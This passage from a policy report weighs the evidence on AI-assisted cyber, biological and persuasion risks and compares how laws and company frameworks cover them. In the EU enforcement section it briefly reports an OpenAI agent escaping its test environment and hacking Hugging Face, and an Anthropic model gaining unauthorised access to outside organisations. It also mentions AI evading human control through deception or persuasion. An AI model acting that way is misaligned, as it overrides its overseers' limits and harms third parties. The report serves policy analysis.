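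That figure makes it unlikely that the clip alone decided which party came first. Fico's party won 23% to 18%, and Slovaks cast almost 3 million votes, so the margin was about 150,000 votes. To decide the result, the clip would have had to make about 75,000 people switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's. If only tens of thousands heard it, nearly all of them would have had to switch. But more people may have heard about the clip from friends, and a smaller effect could still have changed how many seats each party won.

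Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, mentioned in an article in the AI Incident Database, doesn't help show that the clip worked. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so their answers should already reflect any votes the clip changed. Polling errors are a more likely reason for the gap between the exit polls and the count. A lead in polls taken before the clip appeared is more relevant, but ordinary polling error or late decisions made for other reasons could also explain why that lead disappeared.

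Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, doubted that the party had lost votes because of the fakes. He said its own analysis suggested it had done better than its rival among people who decided in the last days. His view is more credible because the party would have had an obvious reason to say so if a hoax had made it lose. Still, it might have won more of these voters without the clip.

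*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues, by contrast, that the clip played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but it describes its analysis as speculative because of a lack of data. *Beyond the deepfake hype* instead emphasises the conditions that already made Slovak voters susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation.

To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to interview the same voters before and after the clip appeared. Even then, comparing those who heard it with those who didn't could mislead, because people in pro-Russian Telegram groups were probably more likely both to hear the clip and to vote for Fico.

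### Posts and conversations

The persuasion experiments can't fill this gap directly because their largest effects come from conversations in which a chatbot answers a person's objections, while most of the campaigns published posts, articles or broadcasts.

The difference in format matters less than it seems, since written messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' British study were about two-thirds as persuasive as conversations. Reach probably matters more. Anthropic traced one Claude-written post to a pro-Russian Telegram channel in Moldova, where it had about 2,000 views. If each view came from a different voter who moved by 6 points, as readers did in the British study, the average opinion in an electorate of 1.5 million would move by

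6 × 2,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 0.008 points.

A campaign publishes many posts, and other outlets may repeat them, so its total effect could be much larger than that of a single post. But many views would come from people who already agreed, lived abroad or scrolled past.

The secret Reddit experiment and the eight-week test of a biased assistant resembled real campaigns more closely, but neither measured whether messages from a real covert campaign changed the opinions of the people who received them.

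Social media companies could do this with data they already have. After finding a network of fake accounts, a platform could survey users who saw its posts and similar users who did not. Users who follow a propaganda channel are likely to agree with it already, so a better test would compare users to whom the platform's software had shown different posts by chance. For campaigns like the one that impersonated the Iranian activist, investigators could also examine the contacts' replies. The operators had collected about 52,000 messages to build profiles of the people they were trying to influence.

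## Why the three risks produce different evidence

Researchers know fairly precisely how far a chatbot can move people's opinions in a conversation, but nobody knows whether an AI-assisted campaign has ever changed an election. Investigators have documented many computer break-ins that used AI, but they can't say how many would have failed without it. In biology, researchers have carefully tested whether AI could help someone cause harm, but nobody has publicly shown that it ever has.

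Cyber now has a controlled experiment. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission). They randomly chose one person in each pair to use an AI agent, and everyone spent eight hours on an identical test network. The AI group found more genuine weaknesses on more machines, although someone without AI got the highest individual score. People with AI also attacked targets outside the permitted area much more often. The same agent working alone never got into an internal machine, so the people evidently added something that this fairly cheap model lacked.

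The table gives the most informative result of each kind in each field.

| Kind of evidence | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level tasks | Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on a virology test, experts 22.1% | Empty |
| Simulation of a whole operation | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in 12 of 12 runs | Empty | Empty |
| Uplift trial | 40 testers found more weaknesses with AI | 153 novices: 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | Empty (closest: AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points) |
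| Survey experiment | Does not apply | Does not apply | 76,977 people moved 9.4 points on average |
| Field experiment | Empty | Empty | Eight weeks with a biased assistant moved support by 1 point, possibly zero |
| Incident record | One criminal took data belonging to about 200 companies | Five cases of worrying research, no harm or intent established | Almost 100 articles by invented journalists in real outlets, effect unknown |
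| Trend series | Length of tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months | Virology scores rose from 39.7% to 57.4% in 14 months | Empty |

Some of the empty cells matter little. Persuasion, for example, hardly needs a benchmark because researchers can test a model directly on people. Five main factors explain the more serious gaps: how often the harm happens, whether it leaves a visible victim or trace, what researchers can ethically test on people, who holds the data, and whether publishing a result is dangerous.

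### How often the harm happens

Cybercrime is common. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report that the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. They also cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They put the modern rate of success for sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero.

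Such a low rate makes a quiet period very hard to interpret. Suppose that a major biological attack would normally happen once in 50 years and that AI has tripled the rate. If attacks happen independently, the probability of three years without one is

- e^(−3 × 1/50) ≈ 94% if AI has had no effect
- e^(−3 × 3/50) ≈ 84% if AI has tripled the rate.

Three years without an attack are likely whether or not AI has tripled the rate of attacks. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a tripled rate only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 74 years without an attack. If at least one attack happened in the first three years, the probability would rise to 74%, a much larger change but still far from proof.

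The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence that could change their minds is likely to arrive in time. For biological attacks, a track record that could reassure them won't arrive in time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion about AI incidents in general.

Intrusions are frequent enough for investigators to detect a change in their rate much sooner. Suppose investigators have long recorded an average of 100 intrusions a year of a certain kind, and then record 130. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a count that high only about once in 400 years. With only one earlier year for comparison, the rise would be less convincing, but chance would still produce one that large only about 3% of the time.

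These calculations assume that intrusions are independent, which they often aren't. The criminal who took data belonging to about 200 companies got it by breaking into a single supplier. The share of intrusions that victims report can also change. If it rises from 10% to 13%, the count goes from 100 to 130 even though the number of intrusions is the same. The rise is informative, but investigators still have to find out what caused it.

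Rarity affects tests of models in the same way. A test that finds no harmful answers can be good evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts meant to show whether a model's rate of harmful answers is at a worrying level or half that. If the worrying level is 1 in 100, finding no harmful answers is stronger evidence than finding one. If it is 1 in 100,000, finding one is about 266 times as informative as finding none.

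Persuasion is common, but a country may hold a national election only every four years, with different candidates and issues each time. Researchers therefore can't learn much by comparing election results from before and after campaigns began to use AI.

### Whether anyone notices

A company that loses data to an intruder can often find out what was taken. A large disease outbreak would be obvious, but its cause might not be. Anthropic points out that the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates naturally would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

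Voters may not notice that they have been persuaded. People change their minds for many reasons, and someone who read a false article three weeks ago may sincerely credit a conversation with a friend for the change. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour sudden, legally visible events. Harms that build up slowly, including subtle persuasion, rarely produce a single event to report.

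General counts of AI incidents therefore can't show which of the three risks is largest. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and describes such figures as severe underestimates. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, although its incident index mixes actual harm with blocked attempts and lawsuits. The documentation for *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public collection of failures by AI agents, advises against using its records to estimate how common such failures are.

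Even clear evidence of the harm may not show that AI was involved, so the best evidence of AI's role is usually the user's conversation with the model.

### What researchers can test on people

Cyber researchers can test attacks on a simulated network, and they can hire people to carry them out, as Yu and colleagues did.

Biologists cannot test a whole attack, because no ethical experiment could include releasing a pathogen. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests concentrate on the early, informational stages of an attack and that there is no agreed way to test AI's effect on the final stages. For those stages, researchers have to rely on expert judgement about harmless substitutes.

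Researchers can test persuasion directly on the people it would affect, which is the main reason the experiments are so large. Having to get consent makes the experiments less realistic, but when researchers ran one on Reddit without consent, the outcry stopped them from publishing the results.

An experiment on real votes could also affect the election, because it has to change some votes to detect an effect. If a chatbot raised turnout from 60% to 61%, a study would need about 37,500 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and the chatbot would bring about 375 additional people to the polls. That could matter in a contest as close as Florida's in 2000. Researchers could reduce the risk by choosing a race that is not expected to be close and dividing the messages equally between the parties, but they could not guarantee that the effects would cancel out.

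### Who holds the data

Many organisations hold evidence about a cyberattack, including the victim, its security company, its insurer and the police. They can check each other's accounts. For example, Microsoft's observations of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks provided a partial check on Anthropic's account. Organisations can also share their data with people who study break-ins more generally. Anthropic worked with the telecommunications company Verizon to include some findings from 832 accounts it had banned in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches.

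In biology, the AI provider may be the only outsider to see what a scientist asks the model. Anthropic expects providers to keep learning things about real use that even governments don't know. But Anthropic's investigators mostly can't see what happens in the laboratory. A security service may know about the laboratory without having access to the chats, and it has good reasons not to publish what it knows.

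Evidence on influence campaigns is split among AI companies, which see the requests, social media companies, which see the audience, and election officials, who may know which audience members voted. Nobody normally combines these records. Researchers running persuasion experiments, however, choose the messages and collect the answers themselves, so they have all the data they need to estimate an effect on attitudes.

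None of these arrangements works well for open-weight models, because no provider has a record of the prompts.

### Whether publishing is dangerous

A cyber researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Attackers can still use the flaw against people who haven't installed the fix, but the danger usually falls over time. Sharing many details of past attacks also helps defenders. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of techniques Anthropic used to classify banned accounts, is largely a product of such sharing. Zhang notes that such frameworks describe what attackers have already done, which makes them less useful for harms that haven't happened yet.

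There is no quick fix for a pathogen that medicine can't treat, so a dangerous result may stay dangerous for decades. Researchers have good reason to keep some methods and results secret, but, as Zhang also points out, secrecy makes it harder for others to check a test's quality or compare it with other tests. The October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the evidence on biological risk as "limited and contested" and said many studies lacked independent replication.

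Anterola and colleagues think trials with experts are biology's closest equivalent to a cyber range. At the time of their study, only Anthropic had run such trials, and outsiders could not repeat them. Cyber ranges also contain secrets, but a government institute can test several companies' models on the same range and publish the success rates without explaining how to break in.

Persuasion findings are less dangerous to publish. Knowing that facts work better than stories might help a dishonest campaign, but the campaign could learn the same thing by testing a few messages itself. The danger of publishing is therefore a major reason outsiders can't check the biology tests, but it explains little about the gaps in persuasion research.

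### The link each field lacks

There is a lot of evidence on what models can do in biology and how much they help people, but very little on attempts and harm. Anterola and colleagues can base their cyber figures for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage on observed attacks or tests. They can observe none of these in biology, so experts have to estimate them, and nobody can check the estimates against real outcomes.

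A larger laboratory trial would not change this. Suppose AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by between 1 and 2, while serious attempts could happen anywhere from once every 10 years to once every 1,000 years. The highest estimate of the risk is then 200 times the lowest. A perfect trial would measure exactly how much AI helps, but the highest estimate would still be 100 times the lowest.

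The evidence on **cyber** risk includes real attempts and harm, but no comparison group of real attackers working without AI. Yu and colleagues' experiment helps by comparing what similar people achieve with and without AI. However, its participants had permission to attack and no reason to hide, and like other uplift trials, it can't show whether AI leads to more attempts.

Collecting more incidents would mostly give investigators more examples of attacks in which someone used AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* quotes a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% in a year. A group that carries out ten attacks every year would add ten to that count in the year it adopted AI, even though it attacked no more often than before.

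Dollar estimates have the same problem. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues put the additional damage from AI-assisted cybercrime at about $68 billion a year. They acknowledge that the figure depends on their assumptions about how much AI increases attacks, and it leaves out any benefit to defenders. They can learn a lot about the total damage from decades of cybercrime data, but not how much of that damage AI adds.

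Research on **persuasion** has not established how changes in reported attitudes affect outcomes such as votes. Recruiting ten times as many people would cut the margin of error to about a third, but researchers would still be measuring answers on a scale. In the petition experiments, facts were among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, which suggests that changes in attitude don't reliably predict what people do.

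Precise averages also don't show how well AI would persuade in other settings. Moving thousands of voters by a few points is quite different from getting one particular official to make a bad decision. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), experts ranked the risks of scenarios in which AI systems might use persuasion to escape human control. They disagreed largely because they had different views of how effective the persuasion would be.

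### Which gaps could close

Some gaps in the evidence come from the nature of the harm. Researchers can't estimate a useful rate of biological attacks as long as attacks remain rare. An election happens only once, so researchers can't rerun it without the AI-written messages. They could estimate the average effect of such messages across many places, but they couldn't use that average to determine what decided a particular election.

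More funding could close other gaps in the evidence. Larger laboratory trials with current models, including trials with trained biologists, would greatly improve the evidence on assistance. Cyber trials can be much cheaper. Yu and colleagues paid the 40 participants in their cyber trial 1,000 yuan each, less than $6,000 in total, while Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Payments are only part of the cyber trial's cost, but a government or an AI company should be able to afford a study with several hundred people and a human security team to oppose them. Few cyber trials have been published, probably more because of priorities than cost.

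Access to data would help persuasion research most. Social media companies could randomly hide a known propaganda network's posts from some users but not others before removing the network, then survey both groups. This would mean knowingly leaving propaganda online for a while, so they would need independent ethical approval and a short time limit. In cyber, investigators could record for every break-in whether they found signs of AI. If AI companies then checked the attackers' accounts where possible, researchers could begin to compare attacks with and without AI.

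Reporting duties could make the incident records more complete. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Better reporting would probably improve the evidence on cyber risks most, because victims of cyberattacks often know that something has happened. For biological risks, reports from every AI company on the accounts it bans could give a first rough count of suspicious requests, provided the companies agreed on what to count. Better reporting would do little for the evidence on persuasion, since voters who have changed their minds don't usually think there is anything to report.

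## Which of the three risks laws and company frameworks cover

The main American and European rules for the most capable AI models all name biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European Union's rules also name persuasion, but a 2023 US executive order and the laws of California and New York do not. In 2025, one leading AI company dropped persuasion from its framework and another added it.

### The US executive order of 2023

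President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its strictest duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The list was open-ended but did not mention persuasion.

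Developers of these models had to tell the government how they were training them, how they protected them from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication or "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". That last phrase probably refers to software that acts on the world, because the order uses almost the same words to define what any AI system does, though a lawyer could stretch it to include persuasion.

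The duties applied by default to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Cyber and persuasion had no lower threshold.

The lower threshold was aimed at different models from those in the laboratory trials. Active Site's novices used chatbots, whereas models trained on biological sequences are specialist tools for tasks such as designing proteins. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on both kinds of model and concluded that it did not support popular fears about either. But they recommended that governments pay more attention to specialist biological models and less to general-purpose ones, which is roughly what the lower threshold did.

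Other parts of the order also gave biology extra attention. The government had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity, and federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders and customers. Screening can stop an attacker whether or not AI helped them, so its value does not depend on how much uplift a chatbot provides.

The order justified its biology measures by what AI might do. One of its cyber measures drew on past events, since it relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. That measure would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models suitable for such activity. On persuasion, the order listed disinformation among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, and it told agencies to study how to label and detect AI-made content. It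 did not ask developers to measure how well their models persuade people.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation mainly by banning certain uses and by placing duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

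These conditions exclude a lot of persuasion. The chatbots in the British experiments changed minds mainly by supplying facts, and a campaign that did so openly and accurately would probably be legal. The operators who used Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist fit the conditions better, since they clearly deceived the people they wrote to. But a regulator would still have to show that the conversations could change people's decisions and were likely to do significant harm, and nobody has published evidence that the conversations changed anyone's mind.

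The Act has milder rules for other political uses. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. New transparency requirements also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). They generally require a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. Legitimate campaigns can easily comply, but covert ones have a strong incentive to hide their use of AI.

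### What the EU code requires

The duties on model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general American threshold. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter explain in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

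The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must assess these four, whatever other risks they identify.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or a few powerful decision-makers. The code emphasises long conversations and people who cannot tell that someone is influencing them. The persuasion experiments support the concern about conversations better than the concerns about hidden influence and personalised targeting.

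A company that signs the code has to take each of the four risks through the same steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. It tests the model, for example with benchmarks, simulations or uplift trials, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
4. It decides, with a margin for error, whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.
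5. It sends the EU's AI Office a report before the model goes on the market.

Persuasion is one of the four specified risks for which a company must use capability levels, so the company has to decide how persuasive a model must be to count as dangerous. For most other risks, it may choose a different criterion if capability levels are unsuitable.

Setting a risk level for persuasion is hard. A company could set it at "more persuasive than a professional", but AI has already passed that level in text conversations. The company could instead choose a shift of 25 points in a single conversation, which no average in the large British study approached. Neither level accounts for how many voters would talk to the model, although the code lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. A cyber team can at least base its levels on whole attacks, such as taking over a hardened network.

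The code is explicitly based on the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. It names the four harms and attaches heavy duties to them, but it does not claim that any of them has happened, so it does not treat any as proven under this report's definition. It treats biology, cyber and manipulation the same way, although the evidence on each is very different.

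### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission can also enforce the rules on prohibited practices.

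The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers when these are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, writes the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

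On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about two such incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient,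 and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

Both incidents were computer intrusions with identifiable victims, and they also raise the question of control over AI agents. A similar case about manipulation would be much harder to start, because the AI Office would first have to learn that the manipulation had happened.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute materially to that harm in one of three ways:

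- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines cyber risk narrowly. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 and the Russian operation against Ukraine would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage they did, because people directed them. An agent that took over a network by itself, as the Astra models did in AISI's test, would fit much better. The law therefore covers the kind of attack that researchers have seen mostly in simulations and leaves out many of the real attacks that investigators have documented.

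The $1 billion damage threshold excludes more of the recorded incidents. The theft of about 200 companies' data through one supplier might count as a single incident, but the companies would still have to lose an average of more than $5 million each to reach the threshold.

SB 53's biology clause includes a comparison much like the one in an uplift trial. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The right comparison is therefore a person with the internet and books. OpenAI's practice of measuring uplift from one model version to the next would not show whether a risk counts under the law.

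None of the three causes includes political persuasion. A chatbot that tricked people out of money without human oversight might qualify, since the law counts theft by false pretences, but only if it took more than $1 billion in one incident. A campaign that changed the result of an election would not count, even with conclusive evidence that it did.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

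Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably have had to report few, if any, of the cyber and biology cases it published in September 2026, so the duty will do little to fill the gaps in the incident record.

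The legislature justified the law by citing concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It treated both hacking and biological attacks as possible harms, although AI-assisted hacking was already happening.

SB 53 also requires an annual review of its definitions, but only those that determine which models and companies it covers. The review does not have to cover the list of catastrophic risks. Adding persuasion would require a new decision by the legislature.

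### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act covers almost the same risks as California's law. The legislature amended the act to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that a cyberattack have no meaningful human oversight. The act's stated reason is also that AI "could" pose catastrophic risks, but it leaves out California's examples.

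The main differences are in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will pay for its work.

New York's law also excludes falls in share value from property damage. If a fake video of a chief executive cut a company's market value by $2 billion, that loss would not count as a catastrophe under the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

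### Congress and the state deepfake laws

Congress has not passed a comparable national law. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $7.5 million, more than double New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

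American states have mostly dealt with political deception by AI through separate election laws. Texas passed an early one in 2019, and by 2025 more than half the states had some law on election deepfakes. These laws typically ban realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates in the period before an election, or require a label. They are meant to stop fakes like the recording of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia, rather than a chatbot that argues for a candidate in text, even if a third of its claims are false.

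These laws were passed because voters may believe the fakes, and courts have had to weigh that danger against free speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice challenged two California laws from 2024. Federal judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a valid interest in protecting elections. But he blocked most of the law against distributing deceptive election content, which he compared to "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down for violating the constitutional right to free speech. He also struck down the companion law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

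The same man and a state legislator challenged Minnesota's law, but in January 2025 a judge refused to suspend it. She found that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief and that the law did not apply to clearly labelled parody, so she did not have to decide whether it violated free speech. She also excluded an expert statement the state had submitted on the dangers of deepfakes, because the expert had used ChatGPT to help draft it and it cited articles that did not exist.

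### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. The company rated each new model from "low" to "critical" in every category, and could not release a model that still rated "high" after it had added safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three categories.

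In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that list with biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A capability must meet five criteria to be on the new list. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and the company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

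OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence campaigns. Persuasion fits the last of the five criteria particularly badly, since a campaign usually takes weeks and its opponents can reply. But persuasion is easier to measure than most of the risks OpenAI kept.

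The change moved OpenAI's main protection from before a model's release to after it. The old framework would have required safeguards for a sufficiently persuasive model even if nobody had misused it. The company now relies much more on enforcing its rules and catching campaign operators, as it did with the Russian and Iranian campaigns it exposed in October 2026. This works for campaigns that leave recognisable traces in their accounts, but it gives no warning if the next model is suddenly much more persuasive.

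### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. These levels are points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The framework already had levels for weapons and cyberattacks.

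A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews whether its safeguards are sufficient before releasing it.

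An average shift of 9 points on a survey question would not meet this definition without evidence about the situation and the resulting harm. A model could be more persuasive than any human debater and still not meet it, so adding manipulation to the framework does not mean that Google DeepMind considers its present models dangerous.

Both companies signed the EU code in the summer of 2025, so their commitments are closer than their frameworks suggest. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation for the European market, only a few months after it removed persuasion from its own list. Outsiders may see little of that work, because the code requires companies to give the AI Office their full framework but to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

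Both frameworks can change again. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. But it defines a framework as a set of measures against catastrophic risks, which do not include political persuasion. A company could probably stop tracking persuasion without having to publish a justification.

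### Coverage by rule

| Rule | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Persuasion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Named, with a lower computing threshold for biological models | Named | Not named as a model risk | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
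| EU code of practice | Named | Named | Named, as harmful manipulation | Voluntary, Commission can enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Named, if the model gives expert-level help | Named, if there is no meaningful human oversight | Not named | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Not named | Takes effect January 2027 |
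| State deepfake laws | Not covered | Not covered | Deceptive fakes about elections only | Vary by state, California's two 2024 laws struck down in 2025 |
| OpenAI's framework | Tracked | Tracked | Removed | Version of April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Tracked | Tracked | Added, as harmful manipulation | Version of September 2025 |

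## Whether the evidence decided what the rules cover

Lawmakers might reasonably be expected to start with the AI risks that have the strongest evidence. Cyber would come first and biology last if they went by observed harm, but persuasion would come first if they went by randomised experiments. Persuasion studies with tens of thousands of people have found clear effects, while the biology laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI.

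The rules fit neither prediction. Six sets of rules deal with the dangers of the most capable models: the 2023 executive order, the EU code, the California and New York laws, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All six name biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only the EU code and Google DeepMind's framework name persuasion. Some of the rules are stricter on biology than on cyber. The executive order had a lower computing threshold for biological models. The two state laws cover a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but not one that gives such help with a cyberattack.

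| If this decided the order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | Cyber | Persuasion | Biology |
| Randomised experiments | Persuasion | Cyber | Biology |
| Size of the worst case | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
| The rules themselves | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |

Some of these rankings are debatable. Persuasion ranks second for observed harm because covert campaigns have reached real audiences, though nobody knows how many people they persuaded.

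The match between the rules and the worst case is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only six ways to rank three risks, so an unrelated explanation would still have a one in six chance of matching the rules. The six sets of rules were also not decided independently. New York copied California's definition, and California's list closely follows the executive order's three examples of dangerous tasks.

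President Biden signed the order in October 2023, before the planning studies of 2024 and two years before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign. By September 2025, when California passed its law, researchers knew much more about all three risks, but the list of risks the rules covered had hardly changed.

### California's argument about evidence

California's lawmakers argued openly about how much evidence they needed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced AI. Casper and colleagues quote his veto message, in which he wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". They also quote a letter to him from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported a sudden rise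 in calls for "evidence-based policy" and pointed out that they implied SB 1047 was not based on evidence.

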